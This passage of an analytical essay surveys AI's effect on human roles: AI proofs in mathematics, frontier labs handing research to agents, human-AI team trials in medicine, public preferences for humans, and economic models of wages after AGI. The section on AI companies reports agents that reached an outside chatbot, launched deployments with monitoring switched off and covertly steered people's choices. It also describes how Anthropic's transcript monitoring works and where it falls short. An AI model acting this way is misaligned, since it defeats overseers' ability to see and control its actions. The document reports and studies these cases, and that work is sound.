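All these curves come from a method Elkies worked out in 2006, which involves slicing a particular surface in the right way. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes the mathematician Andrej Dujella, who calls AI a real participant in the search but points out that a human, twenty years ago, constructed the geometric object behind the records. Samuel Li, a chip engineer and amateur number theorist, has since found several more surfaces that work about as well. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper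 limit. Blair Butler, who helped find one of the record curves, thinks settling the question would take a new idea. Butler's collaborator Lewis Combes sees no hint that any person or computer has one.

This is weaker evidence for a lasting human advantage than it first appears. People are ahead here because Elkies had his idea before capable AI systems existed, and neither people nor AI has had the next idea. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture also shows that AI can produce constructions that experts had not thought of.

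People have improved on AI's ideas as well. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Within weeks, human mathematicians had substantially improved on the result (Quanta Magazine, 2026). They could do this because they could understand what the model had done, whereas a proof that fills 17 million lines is much harder to improve on.

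### Inside the AI companies

AI companies use their models to help build the next ones. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, collects what the companies have disclosed about this. Apollo tests models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In the paper, "handoff" means delegating AI research to AI agents until no person is involved.

By November Claude was writing more than 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. For each day a person worked in OpenAI's research organisation, AI agents did 5.7 workdays. These numbers measure the quantity of work, and, as Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge, nobody is sure how closely that tracks progress in research.

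The share of Anthropic's AI research and development that AI "leads" rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. AI leads a task when an agent does most of it from start to finish after a general request, while people supervise the agent, correct its course and approve the result. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues treat the 26 per cent as a sign that companies are increasingly handing over decisions about safety and deployment. The definition of "leads" does not support that, and they report in their own chapter on decisions that people still make the important ones.

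People still set the broad direction of research. In one Anthropic project, AI agents designed every experiment, and setting the direction was "the only meaningful role a human played". Senior staff, including chief executives, chief scientists and safety committee members, decide on steps that would be expensive or hard to reverse, such as releasing a model.

People can also stop a run, though slowly compared with the speed at which an agent works. In September OpenAI reported that one of its agents had found a way to reach an outside chatbot. An automated monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended two and a half hours after the review began.

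All this supervision slows the companies down. Anthropic has reported that Claude sessions spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for a person. Without the waiting, they would finish five times as fast, so the company has a reason to ask for fewer approvals. Pistillo and colleagues think competition will eventually remove people altogether, and they report that companies expect this in 2027 or 2028. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that it has not reached the point where an AI designs its own successor with full autonomy, and that reaching it is not inevitable.

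### Which tasks depend on ability and which on authority

Four kinds of work keep coming up in these accounts: choosing problems, checking, explaining and deciding. People can lose a task that depends on ability as soon as AI does it better, but they can keep one that depends on authority for as long as a rule reserves it for them and others respect that rule.

Whether people keep **choosing problems** depends on both AI's ability to do it and people's willingness to let it. Riemann, Erdős and Subhash Khot, who proposed the Unique Games Conjecture, all posed their questions without help from AI. AI's best-known work in mathematics so far has been on problems that people posed, which is weak evidence about whether it could choose the next ones. The models that METR asked to design new tests of AI did badly, but Pistillo and colleagues cite reports that agents are getting better at proposing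 experiments. Even if AI came to choose better than people, a company could still have people decide what its computers work on, and a mathematician working by hand could pursue an unfashionable problem without anyone's permission.

**Checking** depends on ability, and in mathematics people have already handed most of it to software. Aaronson noted that by 20 November nobody had needed to retract an AI result that came with a Lean certificate, though several without one had failed. Somebody still has to confirm that the final statement in Lean means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, but that statement is a tiny part of the 17 million lines. Bugs in Lean also once allowed proofs that 0 equals 1, and Aaronson wants developers to fix the remaining weaknesses before an AI exploits them.

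AI companies have nothing like Lean for checking their agents' conduct, because nobody can state in a formal language what good behaviour is. They have to rely on reading transcripts, and there are far too many to read. Automated monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of those, so a person sees roughly one transcript in every one or two million. If an incident produced 5,000 flags at once, reading them all would take almost two years at the usual pace, though staff would presumably work faster.

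Requiring a person to sign off on an agent's work does not help if that person misses the flaws in it. Pistillo and colleagues suggest borrowing a test from American airports, where the security agency projects images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. A company could plant known flaws in its agents' work and count how many get past both the monitors and the staff. They know of no company that has published such a test of its human reviewers.

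Models can explain mathematics too, and Moshkovitz was already relying on one to explain the paper she was reading. But mathematicians want explanations so that people will understand, and a person can't delegate understanding any more than a Go player can delegate learning to play better. If people keep caring about understanding mathematics, that work will remain however good the machines become. The role would be meaningful but usually not decisive, because engineers can use a theorem in their software before anybody knows why it is true.

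**Deciding** is the task that depends most clearly on authority, and people do not always need to be as capable as the machines to do it. OpenAI released its 372 results on the recommendation of an advisory group that includes Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. The group could judge how best to share the proofs with mathematicians before anyone had understood them. Judging whether a new model is safe to release is harder, because the people who decide depend on evidence that AI agents helped produce.

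In one trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people chose the option that their AI agent was secretly promoting 86 per cent of the time. This is less worrying if they would often have chosen it anyway, but it suggests how a person could keep the final say, like Good's United Nations, while an AI in effect makes the decision. Some agents have also escaped supervision without persuading anyone. OpenAI found that its agents had launched other deployments with monitoring switched off.

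It is also unclear which decisions the companies intend to reserve for people. Anthropic is considering a requirement that people review and approve "certain decisions" as agents take on more of its research, but it has not said which. Two bills introduced in Congress in July would give the secretaries of commerce and homeland security emergency powers over dangerous AI systems. Until these or similar bills pass, the people who can stop a run at an AI company are mostly its own employees.

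## Experiments: human supervisors and the preference for people

AI companies still have people approve much of what their agents do, assuming that a person will catch mistakes. Researchers can test that assumption by scoring people alone, AI alone, and the two together on the same task. Even if supervisors added nothing, people might keep some roles because patients, audiences and defendants want a human. Researchers have also tested this preference.

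### Overruling a better judge

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people using AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23. These differences are in Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores.

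The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. Where people were better, the combination outperformed both, with an average gain of 0.46 over people alone. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54.

In one of the experiments, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time on each of two tasks. People sorting real hotel reviews from fake ones were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all of its answers. People identifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI, which was better than either did alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

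Simple arithmetic shows why that judgment matters so much. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right, and a supervisor may reverse any answer. The supervisor reverses 8 of the 10 wrong answers, which is impressive, but also 12 of the 90 right ones. The final score is 90 + 8 − 12 = 86. This supervisor was six times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one, and still made things worse. If the AI is right with probability *p*, supervision raises the score only when

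chance of reversing a wrong answer ÷ chance of reversing a right answer > *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

The ratio has to exceed 9 for an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time, and 99 for one that is right 99 per cent of the time. As the AI improves, its supervisor has to become much better at spotting errors to avoid doing harm. For the hotel reviews, the ratio only had to exceed 2.7, and people did not reach it.

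The formula counts all mistakes equally. A supervisor who causes several small errors but prevents one disaster may be well worth having, and an accuracy score would not show this.

Most of those experiments used AI that could only classify or predict. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, which writes and converses, and used AI agents for nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction. Across 420 papers, people again did better with AI than without it, by 0.53. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a score for AI alone. In those, people working with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35.

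The two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement makes the finding somewhat more credible. But each average combines very different tasks and results, so neither can predict what will happen in a particular hospital or office.

### Doctors and the advice they ignored

Doctors are a harder test than volunteers sorting hotel reviews, because they have years of training in the judgment being tested. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 97 doctors, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, diagnosed difficult written cases of kidney disease. Forty-four worked without AI. The other 53 first wrote down their own diagnoses, then saw suggestions from GPT-5 and could revise. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three.

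Doctors without AI were right 37.2 per cent of the time, and doctors who saw AI suggestions were right 57.5 per cent of the time. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1 per cent.

Most of the shortfall came from doctors not taking good advice. In 178 answers, the doctor started out wrong and GPT-5 was right. The doctors corrected 85 of those answers and left 93 wrong. Of the 69 answers that were right to begin with, only one became wrong after an incorrect suggestion.

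Before seeing the AI's suggestions, doctors in the AI group were right only 25.4 per cent of the time, well below the group that never got any. Perhaps doctors try less hard on a first answer when they know help is coming. The fair measure of the benefit is therefore the 20-point difference between the two groups, not the AI group's 32-point improvement on its own first answers.

Two earlier trials with GPT-4 gave similar results. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 doctors used ordinary reference sources with or without GPT-4. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tried to improve on that result with a better way for doctors and AI to work together. The doctor and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then wrote a comparison pointing out where they disagreed.

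| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (GPT-4) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues (customised GPT-4) | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues (GPT-5) | 37% | 58% | 77% |

The trials measured different things, so the scores are mainly useful for comparisons within each row. The better design clearly helped, and in the trial that used it, the gap between the doctors with AI and the AI alone was small enough to be due to chance. The doctors with AI did not score higher than the AI alone in any of the three trials.

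Everett and colleagues told the AI to form its own view before considering the doctor's, but they noticed signs in the transcripts that the doctor's answer influenced it anyway. That influence would make the AI a poor check on the doctor's judgment.

These were all written cases, with the relevant facts already collected. In a clinic, someone has to ask the questions, examine the patient and notice what is odd. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports a trial with 9,691 patients in 16 Kenyan clinics. Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinicians had AI help and 2.0 per cent of the others, not a significant difference. The help was safe, but any benefit was probably modest. The trial did not test AI working alone, so it cannot show whether the AI would have done better without the clinicians.

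### Doctors and the advice they should have ignored

Supervisors can also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it properly. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 dermatology doctors with CORA, an AI system that cites medical sources for its answers. Each doctor answered 16 questions, saw CORA's answers and sources, judged whether the sources supported the answers, and could then revise their own.

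The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. But citations could mislead them. When CORA was wrong and the doctor was right, doctors gave up their answer in 15 of 23 cases where they thought a source backed CORA, and in 2 of 25 where they saw no support in the sources.

Those numbers are small, and the doctors themselves judged which citations looked supportive, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. The doctors' behaviour was also fairly sensible, since CORA was right more often when its sources supported it. But a supervisor who relies on a usually reliable cue will be fooled when the cue fails, and supervision is meant to catch those cases.

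The courts may push doctors further towards deferring to AI. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, describes simulated trials in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Mock jurors sided with the patient more often when an AI had flagged the problem than when it had agreed with the radiologist. When the AI had flagged it, the radiologist lost 72.9 per cent of the time over the brain bleed and 78.7 per cent over the cancer. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they heard how often the AI made mistakes.

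The AI was right in both stories, so the jurors were not punishing doctors for overruling a bad machine. But a doctor reading a scan does not know whether the AI is right, so the safe course is to agree with it or order another test. A hospital that keeps a doctor in charge as a check on the AI may therefore be paying for someone who has good personal reasons not to overrule it.

### When a person still adds something

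The best counter-evidence comes from Riedl and Weidmann's *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), which uses data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with an AI model. People alone got 55.5 per cent right, and GPT-4o alone got 71 per cent. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by about 24 percentage points, to above the model's own score. Even Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that scored only 39 per cent alone, raised people's accuracy by 16 points.

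People improved with AI even on questions it could not answer by itself, so they were not just copying its answers. The people who did best alone did not always do best with AI. The AI helped people more if they were good at working out what information it had, though this skill did not help them when they worked alone.

Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to an older experiment, in which people saw a fixed piece of advice and could not reply. The benefit disappeared when the AI was wrong, and on every such question people with advice did worse than people without it. Conversation seems to matter, perhaps because a person can question a doubtful step instead of only accepting or rejecting the result. The nephrology trial, in which doctors saw a fixed suggestion, may therefore understate what a doctor and GPT-5 could do together.

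GPT-4o is an old model, however, and some of the gain may come from letting it try again. Later, stronger models can check their own steps, and do. In chess, teams of humans and computers also beat computers alone for some years, until the humans stopped making a difference.

Dividing the work is another way to avoid the problem of overruling. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task than when both did all of it, though this was a pattern across studies rather than a controlled test. Pooling answers can also help. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI models beat groups of only people or only AI models, because people and AI models made different mistakes that partly cancelled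 out.

In a pool like that, nobody has to know when to overrule the machine. A person is useful as long as they get some answers right that the machines get wrong. That can stay true well after machines become better on average, but each person only has a vote and doesn't make the final decision.

### Whether supervisors keep their skill

A supervisor has to be able to do the work, or at least recognise when it is done badly. Relying on AI might erode that ability. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using it. Before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth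 that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined without AI.

Nobody had assigned the patients at random, so the later patients may have had fewer growths. A newer trial found no evidence that doctors got worse after using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The less experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9 per cent of examinations before AI, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent after it was gone. Once the researchers allowed for differences between patients, the last figure was no better or worse than the first. Experienced doctors stayed at about 27 or 28 per cent throughout.

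The Norwegian result is reasonably precise for experienced doctors, and a drop as large as the Polish one would lie just outside its margin of error, although the two studies counted different growths. The result is less informative about beginners, because three of the seven did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. And since AI did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors find more growths, they may never have depended on it. Doctors are most likely to lose skill where AI is good enough to rely on, which is also where a hospital would most want to use it.

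### Handing over personal decisions

Outside experiments, most people who use AI have no duty to supervise it. They ask for advice and decide whether to take it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that such users were giving up their own judgment. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Losing a skill counts only if the person needs it to form accurate beliefs, make authentic value judgments or act on their values, so someone who forgets how to steer by the stars because they have GPS is not disempowered.

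Chat transcripts seldom reveal what a user values, so the researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude over one week in December 2025. About one in 1,300 (0.076 per cent) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In a typical case, Claude confirmed a user's belief that relatives or government agencies were persecuting them. Severe potential to distort users' value judgments or actions was rarer.

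Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software. Some users asked for a complete message to a partner and appeared to send it unchanged. A few came back and expressed regret, and the phrase "it wasn't me" appears in one summary of such cases.

These rates are rough. The classifier agreed with human ratings to within one level of severity more than 95 per cent of the time, which is good but leaves room for error in measuring something so rare. Sharma and colleagues studied one company's product and could see only single conversations, so they missed anyone who acted on bad advice and never mentioned it. Among conversations that users chose to rate, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of user who leaves ratings may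 also have changed.

The study supports only the limited claim that a small minority of people already let AI make personal decisions nobody told them to delegate. Users can take back these decisions at any time, unlike those of a government or a bank. But no competitor or employer forced them to delegate, so people also stop deciding for reasons other than pressure to be efficient.

### Whether people insist on a person

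Even if human supervisors stop improving results, people might still want a human doctor, singer or judge. Whether that preference lasts depends largely on the reason for it. A patient who fears that a machine will miss something should stop objecting once the machine has proved more accurate, but its accuracy is irrelevant to a patient's wish for company from someone who also knows what it is like to be ill.

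Friis and Riley (2025), in *Performance or Principle*, separated these reasons by asking 2,357 Americans about 940 occupations. Given AI's abilities at the time, respondents supported automating 30 per cent of the occupations. When told to imagine AI that clearly outperformed people at lower cost, they supported automating 58 per cent. So a large part of the opposition came from doubts about quality. In 12 per cent of occupations, including caregiving, therapy and spiritual leadership, respondents found automation morally repugnant however well the AI performed.

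That is the most direct evidence available on jobs that people think AI should never do, but it offers limited reassurance. The group of protected jobs is small, and survey respondents don't have to pay for their preferences. People who object to a robot carer in a survey might feel differently when a human carer costs ten times as much. Moral objections can also grow if people have bad experiences with machines.

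**Art** offers a cleaner test, because researchers can change who supposedly made a work without changing the work. Bellaiche and colleagues (2023), in *Humans versus AI*, showed people only AI-generated pictures but told them that some were by humans. People rated the supposedly human pictures higher, especially for profundity and worth. In *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (2023), Horton, White and Iyengar found that people valued art less when it was labeled as AI-made, even if they said they could not tell it from human art. Doubts about quality cannot easily explain that. People valued the art partly because a person had made it, much as chess audiences want to watch a person play.

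Buyers can act on that preference only if they know who made what. Porter and Machery (2024) had ordinary readers judge poems by famous poets and ChatGPT's imitations of them. The readers did slightly worse than chance at telling the two apart, and they rated the imitations more highly when the poems were unlabeled.

How people respond to **care** also depends on both its quality and whether they believe a human provided it. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) found that messages from AI made people feel more heard than messages from humans, until they learned that AI had written them. In nine studies with more than 6,000 participants, Rubin and colleagues (2025) gave people AI-written responses to their troubles, labelling some as human. People found the responses labelled as human more empathic and supportive, especially when they expressed shared feeling. When people wanted emotional engagement,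 they consistently chose a human. It looks as if better machines would not remove this preference, since the AI's words were already as good as a person's.

Resistance to AI in diagnosis is less durable. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) offered students a free stress assessment. About 40 per cent signed up when a doctor would do it and 26 per cent when a computer would, though the researchers told both groups that the accuracy was the same. Participants mainly worried that a machine would overlook what was unusual about them. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as tailored to the individual, or when a doctor kept the final decision. People who want a doctor in charge because of this worry could be reassured by one who doesn't improve accuracy, or even lowers it.

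**Judging** matters more for the displacement claim, because a judge's decisions bind other people. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, found that people rated legal proceedings as fairer with a human judge than with an AI one. The gap narrowed when the parties had a hearing before the AI and when its decisions were easier to interpret. The gap also had more to do with doubts about accuracy and thoroughness than with whether the judge treated people with dignity. If that is right, the public could come to accept AI judges after seeing them decide well, and supporters of human judges would need an argument other than public preference, such as accountability.

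How people use chatbots is a useful check on what they tell researchers. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, including those in which they handed over value judgments. People who say moral guidance should come from humans may therefore still like getting it from AI, at least before they see how the advice turns out. Users gave much lower ratings when their conversations showed signs of actual harm to their value judgments or actions, often including regret. Because no human adviser was available, the ratings do not show whether users preferred AI to a person.

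## Economic models: wages and ownership when machines can do all work

A preference for human carers or performers protects a job only if customers can afford to act on it and the job pays enough to live on. Economists have a more general argument that people will always have something to sell, even to machines that do everything better. It relies on comparative advantage, which is the ability to do a task at a lower opportunity cost than someone else.

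### Why a worse worker still has something to sell

Suppose machines and people can both translate documents and clean hotel rooms, and an hour's work produces the following.

| | Pages translated | Rooms cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 60 | 20 |
| Person | 1 | 10 |

The machine is better at both jobs, but it gives up three pages of translation for every room it cleans, while a person gives up only a tenth of a page. Both sides can gain by trading. If a clean room trades for two pages, a person who cleans for an hour can get 20 pages instead of translating one, and the machine's owner gives up two pages for a clean room instead of three. David Ricardo used the same reasoning in 1817 to explain why a country should trade even with a neighbour that is better at making everything.

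A person can always find work in this example, but the work may not pay enough to live on. Suppose a machine rents for $40 an hour and cleans 20 rooms in that time, at $2 a room. Nobody will pay a person more than that, so someone who cleans 10 rooms an hour can earn at most $20. Manufacturers then build more machines until the rent falls to $4. People still have the comparative advantage in cleaning, but they can now charge only 20 cents a room and earn $2 an hour. Someone who needs $40 a day for food and housing would have to clean rooms for 20 hours.

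In Ricardo's example of comparative advantage, Portugal could not simply add workers when England wanted more wine. The supply of AI workers, however, can grow as fast as people can make chips and supply power, which could push down human wages for work such as cleaning. A cleaner whose wages fell would still be all right if food and housing became cheaper just as fast. Much of the disagreement among economists is about whether that would happen.

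### What a worker is worth when compute can do the job

The clearest model of such an economy comes from the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as knowing how to do every valuable kind of work with a finite amount of compute, or computing power. For each kind of work,

X = L + Q ÷ α

where X is the total amount of work, L is the part that people do, Q is the compute that goes into it, and α is the compute it takes to replace one unit of human labour. The economy's output is

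Y = F(X₁, X₂, X₃, …)

where F describes how the different kinds of work combine. Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, so doubling every kind of work doubles output. He also assumes that total compute grows without limit.

For physical jobs, "compute" includes the energy machines need. Jobs that seem to need a human touch simply have a high α. Restrepo imagines an AI that matches the world's best therapists, never tires and is always available, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a person. The experiments on empathy suggest some people would.

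Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand or become ever more valuable for output to keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay the same size while everything else grows. His examples of bottleneck work include producing energy, delivering goods, science and national security. String quartets are supplementary, because an economy could grow forever with a fixed number of them, and Restrepo thinks hospitality, design, the courts and academic economics might be similar.

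If compute kept growing, AI would eventually work in every bottleneck, even where people had a comparative advantage. Suppose people did all the trucking and AI did everything else. As compute grew, factories would make more and more goods, but the same number of drivers could not deliver them. Delivering one more load would become so valuable that moving some compute from the factories to the trucks would be worthwhile. The same would happen at every other bottleneck. People might still work at the bottlenecks alongside the machines, and some supplementary work might stay entirely human because automating it was not worth the compute.

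Once AI does some of the trucking, the cost of compute sets the drivers' pay. Hiring a driver frees α units of compute for use elsewhere. If each of those units adds A to output, then

wage = A × α

An employer who had to pay more than this would use compute instead. Supplementary work that only people do pays even less, because employers would otherwise have automated it. Wages stay above zero, but they stop rising with output.

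The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers. If all work is bottleneck work, and H people each save α units of compute,

Y = A × (Q + αH)

labour share = αH ÷ (Q + αH)

Take 100 workers who each save one unit of compute a year, and suppose that a unit adds $50,000 to output.

| Units of compute | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10 million | $50,000 | 50% |
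| 900 | $50 million | $50,000 | 10% |
| 9,900 | $500 million | $50,000 | 1% |
| 99,900 | $5 billion | $50,000 | 0.1% |

Workers earn the same in the last row as in the first, but the economy is 500 times as large and the owners of compute receive 99.9 per cent of the income.

This could take a while, judging by Restrepo's figures. He puts the human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ calculations a second and, based on a 2023 estimate, all the world's computers at 10²¹. If replacing a worker takes as much computing as a brain does, replacing eight billion people would have taken at least 80,000 times the compute that existed then, or about 16 doublings. At the long-run limit he cites, 10⁵⁴ calculations a second, people would account for less than one part in 10²⁶ of all computing power.

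The labour share has already been falling without AGI. In the United States it dropped from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019, according to *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026). The paper estimates that more automation would lower the share further but raise average wages.

None of this requires an intelligence explosion. Restrepo also considers an economy in which AI does the science and assumes, as Thorstad does, that ideas get harder to find. Output then grows 1 + 1 ÷ β times as fast as compute, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 2 and compute grows by 20 per cent a year, output grows by 30 per cent. This growth is very fast but never becomes infinite, and the labour share still goes to zero.

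### Better off than in which world?

Restrepo also proves that after AGI arrives, workers as a group earn at least as much as they would have earned without it. To show this, he imagines some of them moving to a zone without AI and producing what they would have produced if AGI had never arrived. In an efficient economy, no such move can raise total output, so these workers must already add at least that much where they are, and their wages equal what they add.

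The result is about total wages, so some people could lose badly while others gain. It also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone needs land or copper, it has to bid for them against the AI economy. In Benzell and Fradkin's podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Seth Benzell compares the zone to a forest where anyone can cut wood to make a tool. A powerful AI might take the wood first. Restrepo replies that AI would also help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that the total income from wages and land would still rise. But workers who own no land would get none of the land income.

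Benzell still gives a 71 per cent chance that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today. He thinks it more than 90 per cent likely that the labour share will fall a long way, but less than 10 per cent likely that it will reach practically zero. His example of a job that AI cannot take is that of the man of priestly descent who, in a Jewish ceremony, receives five silver coins from parents to redeem their firstborn son. Andrey Fradkin thought it easy to imagine a virtual one, but Benzell answered that a human rabbi would decide whether that counted.

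Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, criticise the model on several grounds. They doubt that compute could replace athletes, because human struggle is part of what makes sport worth watching. But they acknowledge that this would not keep the labour share from falling, because AI only has to do enough jobs for output to grow without limit.

The objection to constant returns is more serious. A shortage of rare earth minerals could limit growth no matter how much compute there is. People also change what they buy as they get richer, and they may want satisfying work as well as goods. Neither fits a model in which doubling everything doubles its value.

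Thompson and colleagues also question the assumption that compute will keep growing. Microprocessors improved by 52 per cent a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4 per cent a year between 2015 and 2018. The chips that run AI have kept improving for longer, though they expect these chips to reach the same physical limits. If efficiency stopped improving, doubling compute would mean doubling the spending on it. Machines might then be able to do a job many years before they could do it cheaply enough. One analysis they cite found that even if the cost of computer vision halved every year, people would remain cheaper for decades in many tasks it can already do.

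Their most important criticism is that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation at all. Workers today are between the two, and they benefit from machines that still require human labor. Wages have tended to fall when automation has taken over the most expert parts of a job. Restrepo's own account of the transition allows for this. A worker whose skill is the last obstacle to automating something valuable earns a premium, and loses it when AI learns the skill. If progress in algorithms determines the pace of automation, these losses come suddenly, and total wages may also fall.

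Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, make it possible to see how large the difference could be. They rank tasks by how much compute they require, with a moving threshold between those that machines can do and those that only people can do. Automation crowds workers into fewer tasks, which eventually lowers their wages. Investment adds machines and buildings, which makes the remaining human work more valuable. As long as labour is scarce, the values they chose give

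Y = 0.5 ÷ (Φ² ÷ K + (1 − Φ)² ÷ L)

where Φ is the share of tasks that machines do, K is capital and L is labour. The wage is the output that one more unit of labour would add. At their starting point, where machines do 60.8 per cent of tasks, K is 4.6 and L is 1, the wage comes to about 1.40. With no automation it would be 0.5. With complete automation it is 0.5 again, because a worker is then worth no more than another machine. So workers end up no worse off than in a world without automation, just as Restrepo proved, and 64 per cent worse off than they started.

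Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios.

| Scenario | Spread of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks at once, then a long tail of harder ones | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

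In the two AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18 per cent a year while wages stay flat. This result assumes a limit to how complex human tasks can be. Without one, machines never become able to do all of them, and wages may rise for ever. A limit seems more likely, because a human brain has finite computing power. Anyone who expects machines to surpass people at everything already assumes one.

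A society could still reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs", give priests and judges as examples, and find that wages could keep growing if there were enough of them, even when machines could do everything. Slowing automation would also raise wages, but the economy would lose a growing amount of output. Good wages would not be enough, though, if very few jobs survived. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes an economy in which total labour income collapses while average pay in the remaining jobs does not.

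### Wages too low to live on

Matthew Barnett takes the scarcity of land further. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, he guesses that wages have about a one in three chance of falling below what a person needs to stay alive within 20 years, and a two in three chance within a century. His model adds land to the usual inputs:

Y = T × L^a × K^b × N^c, with a + b + c = 1

T is the level of technology, L is labour (including AI that can do the same work), K is capital and N is land, or anything else that investment cannot increase. If labour and capital both grow *m*-fold while land and technology stay the same, the wage is multiplied by *m*^−*c*.

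How far wages fall depends heavily on *c*, the share of income that goes to land. Natural resources currently receive about 5 per cent of world income, according to Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century*. At that share, a thousandfold expansion lowers wages by 29 per cent, which would be painful but survivable in a rich country. At a share of 30 per cent, the same expansion lowers them by 87 per cent. Trammell and Patel expect the share to stay low for a long time but to approach 100 per cent if people ever fill the world with solar panels and robot factories.

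Better technology could more than make up for this, and Barnett thinks it may do so for many years. He argues that it cannot do so for ever, because even 1 per cent growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years. This is a good argument about the very distant future, but it gives no reason to expect a collapse by 2045. He worries that in the near term AI workers could multiply much faster than railways and factories, leaving too many workers for the equipment.

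When land was scarce before the Industrial Revolution, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because people starved and the labour supply shrank. If AI can do the same work, the lower limit on wages becomes the cost of running the AI. The AI might need less energy than a person, and a large enough AI population could bid up the price of farmland.

Barnett's critic Maxwell Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, objects that AI is not a perfect substitute for people. A perfect substitute would have the same advantage in every job, like a machine exactly ten times as good as a person at both translating and cleaning. Even workers with and without degrees are not perfect substitutes for each other. Tabarrok is right about this, but Restrepo's limit on wages does not require perfect substitution, because α can differ from job to job. Tabarrok's stronger argument is that new technology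 and capital have kept raising wages even as billions more people joined the workforce. He admits that fairly expensive robots with roughly human intelligence would be bad news if they replaced many workers without speeding up technology much or making society much richer.

### Whether people will go the way of horses

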